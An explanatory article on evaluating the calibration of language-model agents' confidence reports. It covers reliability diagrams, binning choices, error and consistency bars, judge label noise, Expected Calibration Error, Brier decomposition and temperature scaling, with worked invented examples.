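# Reliability diagrams and Expected Calibration Error for language-model agents, and what temperature scaling can and cannot correct

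## What an agent's confidence is a prediction of

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a task, chooses an action such as editing a file or calling a search tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops. Many agents can also report a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 given as the probability that the output is correct or the task succeeded. Confidences are well calibrated when they match the observed success rates, so that about 80% of the tasks an agent gives 0.8 succeed. Researchers plot this match in a reliability diagram and summarize it in one number, Expected Calibration Error (ECE). When the match is poor, they often try temperature scaling, a correction with a single fitted constant that became standard for classifiers. Using these methods requires knowing which outcome the confidence predicts, and for agents this needs some explanation.

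### One task and its two numbers

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. A coding agent had to make the catalogue's search return a missing identifier, and its patch added one line to the list of fields that the search fetches. A reviewing agent running on the same model gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct, but the patch failed. Another reviewer, prompted to look for bugs, reported that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

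The verdict came from tests outside the agent. The task is from *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 problems from real code repositories. Each problem has tests that fail on the old code and must pass after the fix, plus tests that passed before and must still pass. The success label is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. The first reviewer's verdict on OpenLibrary therefore yields the pair (0.85, 0), and every calibration measurement starts from a list of such pairs. The label covers the whole trajectory, meaning the agent's full sequence of steps, tool calls and observations on that task.

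A single confidence estimate and its outcome show very little about calibration. If the 85% is well calibrated, 15 in 100 such patches should fail, and this may have been one of them. Testing calibration takes a set of tasks, and the base rate, the share of those tasks that succeeded, then matters. On the 100 tasks that Kaddour and colleagues drew from SWE-bench Pro, the base rate was 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 22% for Gemini 3 Pro and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

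### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Write c for the confidence and Y for the success label. Calibration then means

P(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every value p that the confidence takes.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that 80 of 100 predictions made at 0.8 confidence should be correct. Overconfidence is confidence above the success rate. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers predicted 73% success on average, but 35% of the patches worked, so they were overconfident by 38 percentage points.

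Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that a forecaster who gives every task the base rate has perfect calibration and no idea which tasks will fail. Telling them apart is discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is easier to think of it as a contest between pairs. Draw one success and one failure at random: AUROC is the probability that the success had the higher confidence, with a tie counting half. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) applies it to agents in this form:

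AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻),

where c⁺ belongs to a success and c⁻ to a failure. Suppose two tasks succeed, with confidences 0.9 and 0.6, and three fail, with 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Of the six possible pairs the success wins four and ties one, so AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Halving all five confidences lowers their average from 0.64 to 0.32, against a base rate of 0.40, but doesn't change their ranking or the AUROC. Any correction that changes the confidences but not their order leaves discrimination unchanged.

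The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and label, (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)², and lower is better. The OpenLibrary pair contributes 0.85² ≈ 0.72; if the patch had worked, it would have contributed 0.15² ≈ 0.02. The five invented tasks score 0.252 with their original confidences and 0.213 with the halved ones. A constant confidence of 0.40 scores 0.240, so the original confidences do worse than this uninformative forecast despite their ranking ability, while the halved ones do better.

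*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.25 as the chance level for the Brier score, which is the score for always predicting 0.5. This baseline is too lenient for agents on hard tasks. If only 22% of attempts succeed, always predicting 0.22 scores 0.17, so an agent with a Brier score of 0.20 would do worse than one that always predicts the base rate.

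### Where the number comes from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A single probability p can also be put on an unbounded scale by converting it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.85 has about 1.7 and 0.99 has about 4.6. Temperature scaling and related methods adjust logits or log-odds, then convert the results back to probabilities.

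**Token-probability confidence** uses the softmax outputs directly. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) test averaging the token confidences over the agent's last step and over the whole trajectory. The model already computes these probabilities, so using them takes almost no extra computation, but the developer needs access to them, and commercial interfaces often don't provide it. The choice between averaging and multiplying the probabilities also affects the score. Two hundred tokens at 0.99 each have an average of 0.99 but a joint probability of about 0.13, so multiplying gives nearly any long output a low confidence. Lin and colleagues note that correcting for length reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it.

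A more basic difficulty is that a token probability is a prediction of the next token. Whether it also helps predict task success is an empirical question, and the early evidence is discouraging. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), recalibrated token probabilities separated successful trajectories from failed ones less well than any other signal in the comparison. Signals from the model's internal activations did best in all nine combinations of model and environment, but reading them requires even deeper access to the model than reading token probabilities does.

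**Stated confidence** is a number that the model writes when asked. Zhang and colleagues add a line to the agent's final prompt asking for a percentage after the answer. This needs only the model's text output and uses a few extra tokens, so it suits agents built on closed models. Lin and colleagues worry that, because the model generates this number the same way it generates any other text, the number may be right on average over many tasks without reflecting what happened inside the model on any one of them.

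An agent may also fail to state a usable confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a model with 7 billion parameters write a confidence tag after every action, and entered 0.5 wherever the tag was missing or malformed. In one comparison on WebShop, a simulated online store, only 8% of the untrained model's outputs had a usable tag. Most of its "confidences" would therefore be the filler value, and the ties alone would keep AUROC near 0.5. The measured AUROC was 0.502, which reflects formatting more than self-assessment.

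**Semantic confidence** is the share of sampled answers to a question that have the same meaning as the answer given. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains that samples must be grouped by meaning because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer but have different token probabilities. The paper uses a second language model to reduce each sampled text to a short answer. If seven of ten samples reduce to "Paris", the semantic confidence in Paris is 0.7.

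This method also works from text alone, but k samples take k times as much compute as one, and grouping the answers takes more. It also has a small statistical bias, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) analyse in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. Picking the most frequent answer and reporting its frequency in the same samples overstates that frequency on average, because the answer may have come first partly by chance. Measuring the frequency on fresh samples removes this upward bias. They also mention that agreement differs from correctness. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and taking more samples does not fix that.

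Repeatedly sampling an agent can take a long time. The coding runs of Kaddour and colleagues took up to about 15 minutes each, so ten samples could mean two and a half hours of running time for one confidence estimate. Grouping the samples by meaning is also harder, because "same meaning" is fairly clear for answers about the capital of France but much less clear for two patches. Lin and colleagues give the example of two different database queries that return the same result, and of identical tool calls that return different results because the environment changed in between.

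### A fixed list of answers, and a verdict from outside

Most calibration terms come from classifiers, where confidence is simpler to interpret than it is for agents. An image classifier with 100 categories computes 100 logits, which softmax turns into probabilities. The category with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the confidence. The true category is one of the 100, so the confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to its prediction being correct, and the label shows whether it is.

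Multiple-choice questions put a language model in nearly the same position. Kadavath and colleagues found their largest models well calibrated when the options were lettered and the model answered with a letter, usually a single token. They would not expect the same calibration if the model had to answer without being given the options, because its probability would be spread over "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and many other phrasings.

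An agent does not choose from a fixed list of answers. Many different patches could fix the OpenLibrary search, and softmax assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, not to the outcome "the tests will pass." Someone therefore has to decide how to turn token probabilities, a written percentage or a vote among samples into a prediction of an outside grader's verdict. What the confidence predicts then depends partly on the grader's standards.

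A pilot in *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows how much those standards matter. A coding agent attempted five SWE-bench tasks without seeing the tests. On average, its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests, but only one of the five tasks counted as solved. If the agent had given each task a confidence of 0.8, it would have looked about right against the share of tests passed and far too confident against the success label. Five tasks from one repository are not enough to draw conclusions about agents in general.

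Tests can fail a sound solution or pass a flawed one. Deng and colleagues specify class and function names in their tasks because a sound solution with different names would otherwise fail. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) reports that many patches that pass a benchmark's unit tests fail a project's broader checks because of style problems or hidden regressions.

When no test exists, a judge decides whether the agent's answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues had another language model compare each final answer with a reference answer, and this judge agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time on the subset they checked. Even with agreement this high, the judge's errors affect measured calibration. If an agent is right on 98 of 100 tasks and reports 0.98 confidence on each, it is perfectly calibrated. But a judge that mislabels 5% of both right and wrong answers would credit it with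 about 93 successes, making it appear overconfident by about five points.

### Before, during and after the task

What a model's confidence predicts also depends on when the model is asked for it. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer, the probability that they would answer a question correctly, called P(IK). They contrast this with P(True), the probability a model gives to a particular answer being correct after seeing that answer.

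Kaddour and colleagues apply the idea to agents. Before the task, their estimating agent can read the issue and the repository but cannot run or change anything. During the task, it gives an estimate after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it sees the repository with the finished patch applied. The estimator is a separate agent on the same underlying model, so its estimate is a prediction about another agent's work.

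These forecasts all concern the same label, and they can differ widely even when each is calibrated. On tasks with a 35% base rate, an estimator that can't distinguish the tasks beforehand should assign 0.35 to every one, while a flawless reviewer of the finished patches would assign each 0 or 1. The reviewer has more information, so its forecasts have better discrimination.

A confidence score given at each step of a task could be the probability that the step is correct or that the whole attempt will succeed. Hathidara argues for the second reading, because long tasks usually allow many valid routes, so there is often no fact about whether a given step was "the correct one". Every step in an attempt then gets the same label, which is whether the attempt succeeded.

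A confidence reported at step 30 may separate successes from failures because it reflects how easy the task is, how well this attempt is going, or merely how close the episode is to ending. In Hathidara's recorded trajectories, a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached AUROCs between 0.787 and 0.855, and it matched or beat the model's trained confidence in two of the three environments. Lin and colleagues therefore define calibration separately for each checkpoint, over the trajectories that reach it. Pooling the checkpoints can hide miscalibration, because underconfidence early in the episode can cancel overconfidence near the end.

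## How to draw a reliability diagram from task results

To draw a reliability diagram, take one confidence and one success label from each run, group the runs by confidence, and plot each group's success rate against its average confidence. Weather forecasters had such diagrams by the 1970s, according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), and several of the precautions below come from their field. The precautions matter more for agent evaluations, which may have only a hundred expensive runs, whereas a forecaster gets a new outcome every day for free.

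### From runs to points

The first step is to define the event that the confidence predicts. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks that define success differently. On τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk, a run succeeds if the database ends in the right state, for example with the customer's flight correctly changed. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and file handling, the final answer must match a reference answer exactly, apart from minor formatting. An agent could get the facts right and still fail on GAIA, so when the researchers ask for its confidence, they also tell it to consider whether the answer has the requested format.

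The next step is to collect one confidence value per run. Rabanser and colleagues show the agent its full history after the task and ask for a number from 0 to 100, which they divide by 100. If the reply contains no readable number, they substitute a value based on how many errors the run had. These substitutes can distort the result, as Hathidara's filler value of 0.5 can, so the diagram should come with a count of them.

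Some agents report a confidence at every step. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives each trajectory one success label and combines the step confidences into one score before binning. This score can vary widely with the combining rule. If an agent reports 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 over three steps, the mean is 0.77, the minimum is 0.5 and the product is about 0.41. These values would put the same run in three different places on the diagram, so apparent miscalibration could result from the rule.

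Next, divide the confidences into bins. For a bin b that holds n_b runs, compute

mean confidence = (1/n_b) Σ cᵢ and success rate = (1/n_b) Σ yᵢ,

with both sums over the runs in the bin. Plot the mean confidence horizontally and the success rate vertically, and add the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Points below the diagonal show overconfidence and points above it show underconfidence. A point based on 3 runs looks just like one based on 300, so add the counts too. *Classifier Calibration* describes three ways to do this: print the number beside each point, scale the marker, or put a histogram of the confidences next to the diagram.

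Some older diagrams plot each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the mean confidence. The survey illustrates the problem with two bins, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. Suppose a classifier gives four cases a confidence of 0, and one is positive, and gives another four a confidence of 1, and three are positive. The observed rates, 0.25 and 0.75, match the bin centres, so the plot looks perfect. Plotted at the mean confidences, 0 and 1, both points are off the diagonal by 0.25. Using the centre can misplace a point by up to half the width of its bin.

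### An invented example with 100 tasks

The numbers in this table are invented. An agent attempts 100 tasks once each and states one of five confidences after each attempt.

| Confidence | Tasks | Successes | Success rate | Gap | Standard error of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.65 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
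| 0.85 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The diagram has five points, all below the diagonal. Its left half is empty because the agent never stated a confidence below 0.55. The agent's average confidence is 0.81, but it solved 42 of the 100 tasks, and the gap is widest where it was most confident. (Weighting the five gaps by the number of tasks gives the ECE, 0.39.)

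The slope of the points also shows whether success becomes more likely as confidence rises. Here the success rate rises from 0.30 to 0.50 as confidence rises from 0.55 to 0.95, so higher confidence identifies only somewhat better attempts, and the AUROC is 0.56. A horizontal row of points would mean that confidence had no relation to success.

Which point on the diagram matters most depends on how the confidence will be used. In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) describe a tool-using agent that has a model score each draft program from 1 to 10 before anything runs, and stops revising when a draft gets the top score. They report that calibration in the top bin is good enough for this stopping rule even where calibration over all the scores is poor. In the invented example, a user who accepts only work with a confidence of 0.95 would mostly care about the rightmost point,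 where half of the work is wrong.

### Error bars and consistency bars

If the runs are independent, a success rate r measured on n runs has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n). For the leftmost point in the example, this is √(0.3 × 0.7/10) ≈ 0.14. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 0.02 to 0.58, which includes the diagonal's value of 0.55. Taken alone, this point is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, even though it lies 0.25 below the diagonal.

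The formula is unreliable for small bins. When every run in a bin ends the same way, it gives a standard error of zero, so ten successes in ten runs would imply that the true rate is certain to be 1. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small counts, runs from 0.72 to 1.00 for those ten runs. For the leftmost point it runs from 0.11 to 0.60, which still includes 0.55.

Short error bars require many runs. At a success rate of 0.4, a standard error of 0.05 requires 96 runs in the bin, so ten equally filled bins require 960. If each run takes up to 15 minutes, like the coding runs of Kaddour and colleagues, all 960 could take 240 hours in sequence. With 100 tasks, it makes more sense to use four or five bins and accept wide error bars.

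Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams*, start from the diagonal instead. Suppose the agent were perfectly calibrated. How far from the diagonal would its points land by chance? Their consistency bars show the answer. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) sets out the resampling behind them:

1. From the observed confidences, draw a new set of the same size, with replacement.
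2. Give each drawn confidence an artificial label, which is 1 with probability equal to that confidence.
3. Bin these artificial pairs and record the success rate in each bin.
4. Repeat many times, and draw a bar in each bin between two percentiles of the recorded rates.

The paper uses 1,000 repetitions and the 5th and 95th percentiles. A consistency bar surrounds the diagonal and shows where a calibrated agent's point would usually fall, whereas an ordinary error bar surrounds the observed point and shows which true success rates could plausibly have produced it. If the confidences and bin counts stay fixed, you can compute the consistency bars from the binomial distribution without resampling.

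In the invented example, the binomial bars run from 0.3 to 0.8 at confidence 0.55 and from 0.4 to 0.9 at confidence 0.65. The observed rates, 0.3 and 0.4, are at the lower ends of these bars. At 0.75 the bar runs from 0.60 to 0.90, so the observed 0.40 is far outside it, and the two points further right are even more extreme. The evidence of overconfidence therefore comes mainly from the 80 tasks at 0.75 and above. The two left-hand bins also give stronger evidence when combined, because a calibrated agent would average 12 successes on those 20 tasks and would get the observed 7 or fewer only about 2% of the time.

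Even if the agent is calibrated, about one point in ten will fall outside its 90% bar, so one such point in a ten-bin diagram means little. A point inside a long bar is also weak evidence of calibration. For example, if an agent succeeds on 40% of the tasks to which it gives a confidence of 0.55, its point would still fall inside the first bar, which is based on ten tasks, more than 80% of the time.

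### Choosing the bins

Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into intervals of the same length, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. They are easy to read, and the same bins can be used for two agents. But when confidences cluster, for example above 0.9, one point represents nearly all the runs, and the other bins contain only a few runs each or none.

Equal-count bins each hold the same number of runs but vary in width. This splits up the crowded region and makes the points about equally precise. Equal-count bins work well for token-probability confidences, which can take hundreds of different values. Stated confidences tend to repeat a few round numbers, so runs with the same confidence may have to be split between bins.

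In the invented example, five bins of 20 tasks would put the 0.55s and 0.65s in one bin and the 0.75s in the next. The third bin would need 20 of the 30 tasks at 0.85, with nothing to determine which 20. If the software takes them in file order, the success rate in that bin could be anything from 0.10 to 0.60, depending on where the 12 successes among those 30 tasks appear in the file. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, identify repeated values at bin boundaries as the typical reason diagrams with equal-count bins remain unstable. Keeping tied confidences together avoids this but makes the counts unequal.

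Equal-width bins have a similar problem at their edges. *Calibrate* (2022) includes the upper edge in each bin, so a confidence of exactly 0.80 falls in the same bin as 0.75. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) includes the lower edge, so 0.80 falls in the same bin as 0.85. This hardly ever matters for a classifier with continuous outputs, but an agent that says "80%" on a third of its tasks can get a visibly different diagram from each rule. When an agent uses only a few distinct values, the simplest solution is to plot one point per value instead of binning, as in the invented example.

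An empty bin should have no point on the plot. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* sets the success rate of an empty bin to zero so that its formulas remain defined. This is harmless in a weighted average, where an empty bin has zero weight, but a point plotted at zero would look as if the agent had failed every task in that bin. A line drawn across the gap is also misleading, because it suggests measurements at confidences the agent never gave.

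Even without ties or gaps, the number of bins can change the diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot 92 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and get three very different diagrams. An evaluator with that little data should at least try a few bin counts before describing the shape of the curve.

### Diagrams without a choice of bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid the choice of bins by using isotonic regression, which fits the data as closely as possible with a curve that never falls. They assume that higher confidence should not go with a lower chance of success. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the curve. It sorts the runs by confidence and computes the success rate at each distinct value. Wherever a rate is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two groups and uses their combined rate. It repeats this until no rate is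 lower than the one before it.

The five invented tasks from the discussion of AUROC illustrate the algorithm. The only task at confidence 0.3 failed, one of the two at 0.6 succeeded, the only one at 0.8 failed, and the only one at 0.9 succeeded. The success rates are therefore 0, 0.5, 0 and 1. The drop from 0.5 to 0 breaks the rule that the rate must not fall as confidence rises, so the algorithm merges the tasks at 0.6 and 0.8 into a group of three with one success. The fitted rates are then 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. A flat stretch on the diagram corresponds to a bin, and the data determine its position.

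The success rates in the 100-task example never fall as confidence increases, so the method leaves them unchanged. It joins the points at 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 into one flat stretch covering 60 tasks with 24 successes. Across that range, the success rate did not rise with confidence.

Everyone who runs the method on the same data gets the same result, which is an advantage over hand-picked bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues also show uncertainty with consistency bands around the diagonal or confidence bands around the fitted curve. Their software treats forecasts as discrete when all distinct values are at least 0.01 apart, and then plots a dot for each value. Whole-number percentages from an agent meet this condition.

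If an agent were most confident about its worst attempts, an ordinary binned diagram would show success falling as confidence rose. The isotonic curve cannot fall, and *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes that violations of this assumption appear as horizontal segments. A flat segment can therefore hide a decline, so the raw rates are worth checking too. The ends of the curve also need careful reading in small samples. In the five-task example, a single success puts the fitted rate at confidence 0.9 at 100%.

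### Repeated runs and mixed tasks

Running each task several times puts more results in the bins, but those results may not be independent. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their 26 τ-bench tasks five times, which gave 130 runs per agent but still only 26 different tasks. If an agent misreads a refund policy once, it may misread it in all five runs, with similar confidence each time.

Repeated runs of a task add less information the more similar their outcomes are. With k runs per task and a correlation ρ between outcomes of the same task, the variance of the overall success rate is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be if all runs were independent. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 130 runs give about as much information as 43 independent ones. If all five runs of a task always ended the same way, the 130 runs would give only as much as 26. Rabanser and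 colleagues found that outcomes often varied between runs of the same task, so repetition adds some information, but less than the same number of independent runs would.

The usual remedy is to resample by task. Each of perhaps 1,000 resamples draws 26 tasks with replacement from the original 26 and includes all five runs of a task each time it comes up. Binning the resampled runs gives a success rate for each bin. The spread of a bin's success rates across resamples gives an error bar that accounts for the repeated runs. Resampling individual runs would treat five versions of the same mistake as independent evidence and usually make the error bars too short.

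Consistency bars also need to account for correlation between cases. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that their bands assume independent, or at least exchangeable, cases. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, studied correlation in wind power forecasts, where one windy hour tends to follow another. In their simulations, bars that allowed for this correlation had significantly better coverage than bars that assumed independence. They think independence may be an acceptable assumption for yes-or-no forecasts, because the cases in any one bin may be scattered at random over the period. This is less likely to be true of repeated agent runs, because five attempts at the same task will often get similar confidences and so land in the same bin.

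Mixing easy and hard tasks can also hide miscalibration, and error bars don't reveal it. Suppose an agent's stated confidence is 0.7 on every task, and it succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. If half the tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 0.7 and the diagram's single point lies on the diagonal. The agent is calibrated on this mixture, but it is underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. If four fifths of the tasks were hard, the point would drop to 0.58 without any change in the agent.

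With enough tasks, separate diagrams for each difficulty level show directly how calibration varies with difficulty. GAIA divides its 165 validation tasks into three levels, an average of 55 per level, so five equally filled bins would hold about 11 tasks each. With bins that small, comparing average confidence with the success rate at each level may be more useful than drawing three full diagrams. Rabanser and colleagues found modestly worse calibration on harder GAIA tasks on average, though results varied considerably between models.

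### When the success labels are wrong

The steps so far assume that the task labels are correct. An earlier audit of the airline part of τ-bench found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues based their main results on the other 26 tasks and compared them with results on the full set. Measured accuracy was higher on the verified tasks, and calibration was noticeably better. Their explanation is that an agent can solve a task, correctly report high confidence, and then lose credit because the answer key is wrong. Such cases make the agent look overconfident on the diagram.

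This explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes the tasks as well as the labels. An ambiguous instruction can make a task harder and its label wrong, so removing ambiguous tasks may leave an easier set. If the agent's confidence stays high on both sets, easier tasks alone will shrink the gap. A cleaner test would correct the labels and keep all 50 tasks. Wrong labels can't explain all of the overconfidence, since most of the agents remained severely overconfident on the verified tasks.

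A model acting as judge introduces errors of the same kind. Suppose the judge gets a fraction e of both successes and failures wrong. If the true success rate in a bin is r, the measured rate is

r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e = r + e(1 − 2r).

Errors of this kind leave a true success rate of 0.5 unchanged and pull every other rate toward it. The judge of Zhang and colleagues agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time, so e would be between 0.05 and 0.10 if the experts were right. A true rate of 0.95 then becomes about 0.91 to 0.86, and a true rate of 0.30 becomes 0.32 to 0.34. If the agent's confidence in that second bin was 0.80, the judge's errors make the agent look slightly less overconfident than it is.

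A real judge may make one kind of error more often than the other, and the agreement rate doesn't show which. With 90% agreement and a true success rate of 0.50, the measured rate would be 0.40 if every error were a correct answer marked wrong, and 0.60 if every error were a wrong answer marked correct. The errors can also be concentrated in one bin. In the invented example of 100 tasks, 90% agreement means ten wrong labels. If all ten were correct solutions marked as failures at confidence 0.95, the true count in that bin would be 25 successes out of 30, and correcting the labels would move the rightmost point from 0.50 to 0.83.

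More runs would shorten the error bars but not remove this displacement, because the bars measure only chance variation. People can detect it by checking a random sample of labels in each bin. Checking only the confident failures, where a wrong label seems most likely, would correct the successes that the judge missed but not its false successes, so the agent would look better calibrated than it is.

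## What Expected Calibration Error measures and what it misses

Expected Calibration Error (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points of a reliability diagram and the diagonal, with each point weighted by its number of tasks. It is the most commonly reported calibration measure, but an agent can have an ECE of 0 even if its confidence is useless for finding failures. When tested on 100 tasks, a perfectly calibrated agent can also easily have an ECE of 0.10.

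### The formula and its lower bound

In its population form, which refers to success rates over an unlimited supply of tasks, the definition is

ECE = E |P(Y = 1 | c) − c|,

where E averages over the confidences that the agent gives. An evaluator with N tasks has to estimate those success rates, usually from bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where the sum runs over the bins, accuracy_b is the success rate in bin b and confidence_b is the mean confidence there. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, trace the measure to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, which left the binning rule open. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, and 15 such bins became the usual choice. Because the binned figure is only an estimate, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read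 the E as "Estimated".

For the invented agent with 100 tasks, weighting the five gaps by their shares of the tasks gives an ECE of

0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.39.

The agent's mean confidence is 0.81 and its base rate is 0.42, and the difference between them is also 0.39. This follows from the triangle inequality, by which the size of a sum is never larger than the sum of the sizes:

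|Σ (n_b/N)(accuracy_b − confidence_b)| ≤ Σ (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

The left side is the distance between the base rate and the mean confidence, because the weighted bin averages add up to the overall averages. The right side is the ECE. So ECE is never smaller than |mean confidence − base rate|, and the two are equal when the errors in all bins have the same sign, as in the example.

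The bound can be used to check results published without a diagram. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues were overconfident by 38 percentage points on average, so their ECE was at least 0.38 with any choice of bins. If a paper reports an ECE smaller than the gap between the mean confidence and base rate it reports, either the paper contains a mistake or the software used bin centres instead of mean confidences.

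It also means that when an agent is overconfident in every bin, ECE contains no information beyond those two averages. The binning hardly matters in that case, since a single bin holding all 100 tasks would also give 0.39.

ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident. An agent that succeeds on 81% of its tasks with a mean confidence of 0.42 could also have an ECE of 0.39. Its users would check a lot of good work unnecessarily, whereas users of an overconfident agent with the same ECE would accept a lot of bad work. Reporting the mean confidence and base rate next to the ECE shows the direction of the error and requires no extra data.

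### A useless forecast with no calibration error

Suppose the agent in the example had given a confidence of 0.42 on all 100 tasks. The diagram would have a single point, at a confidence of 0.42 and a success rate of 0.42, and the ECE would be 0. The AUROC would be 0.5, because every comparison between a success and a failure would be a tie.

The constant 0.42 has an advantage because it was calculated from the same results used to score it. On 100 new tasks with the same underlying success rate, the observed rate would usually differ from 0.42 by a few percentage points, and the ECE would average about 0.04. That is still a tenth of the original agent's ECE, even though the constant uses no information about individual tasks.

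An agent can also have a high ECE even when its confidence separates successes from failures perfectly. A second invented agent succeeds on 50 of 100 tasks, and gives a confidence of 0.51 to every success and 0.49 to every failure. A user who accepts only work with a confidence above 0.5 will never accept a failure, and the AUROC is 1. But the success rate is 1 at confidence 0.51 and 0 at confidence 0.49, so both groups are 0.49 away from the diagonal and the ECE is 0.49. Its ECE is worse than that of the first agent, whose AUROC was 0.56.

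The Brier score penalizes the constant forecast for being uninformative. The first agent's Brier score is 0.40, while a constant 0.5 scores 0.25 on the same tasks and a constant 0.42 scores 0.244, so the agent's confidences are far worse than an uninformative forecast. The second agent ranks its tasks perfectly but scores 0.240, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant 0.5 scores on those tasks. The Brier score therefore does not replace AUROC.

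### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 how the two properties combine in the Brier score. Write r for the base rate and put all tasks with the same confidence in one group. Then

Brier score = Σ (n_b/N)(confidence_b − accuracy_b)² − Σ (n_b/N)(accuracy_b − r)² + r(1 − r).

The first term is called reliability, although a larger value means worse calibration. It uses the same gaps as ECE, but squares them. The second term, resolution, measures how much the success rate differs between groups, and a larger value lowers the score. The last term is the uncertainty that comes from the base rate. It is the Brier score of always predicting r, and nothing the agent reports can change it. (If the groups are bins with mixed confidences, the formula needs small extra terms for the variation inside each bin.)

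For the first agent the terms are

0.3985 = 0.1585 − 0.0036 + 0.2436.

Miscalibration adds 0.1585 to the base-rate term, and resolution subtracts only 0.0036. Replacing each stated confidence with the success rate of its group would remove the reliability term and lower the Brier score from 0.3985 to 0.2400, but that is only 0.0036 better than the constant forecast. A perfect ranking followed by perfect calibration would bring the score to 0.

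The observed resolution of 0.0036 may be due to chance. If all five groups had the same true success rate, chance alone would still produce an average resolution of about 4 × 0.2436/100 ≈ 0.010. The observed value is lower, so these 100 tasks give no real evidence that the agent's confidence separates successful attempts from failed ones.

For the second agent, resolution is 0.25, the highest value possible at a base rate of 0.5, and reliability is 0.2401. Recalibration would take its Brier score from 0.240 to 0. Although the two agents have similarly bad ECEs, recalibration can solve the second agent's problem but not most of the first's. Lin and colleagues conclude more generally that a useful confidence needs both reliability and resolution.

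### How small samples inflate ECE

ECE counts a gap between confidence and success rate as error in either direction, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. To calculate the effect, suppose a perfectly calibrated agent attempts 100 tasks and gives ten of them a confidence of 0.05, ten a confidence of 0.15, and so on up to 0.95.

In the group at 0.45, the expected number of successes is 4.5. The actual number must be whole, so even the closest results, 4 or 5 successes, leave a gap of 0.05. The average gap under the binomial distribution is 0.129. At 0.05 and 0.95, where outcomes vary less, the average gap is 0.060. Averaging over all ten groups gives an expected ECE of 0.104, although the true ECE is 0.

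Finer bins increase this inflation. With twenty bins of five tasks each, the expected ECE is about 0.14. With one task per bin, it is about 0.33, because a single outcome is 0 or 1 and the confidence usually lies between them. For a fixed number of bins, the inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it from 0.10 to 0.025 with ten bins requires about 1,600 tasks.

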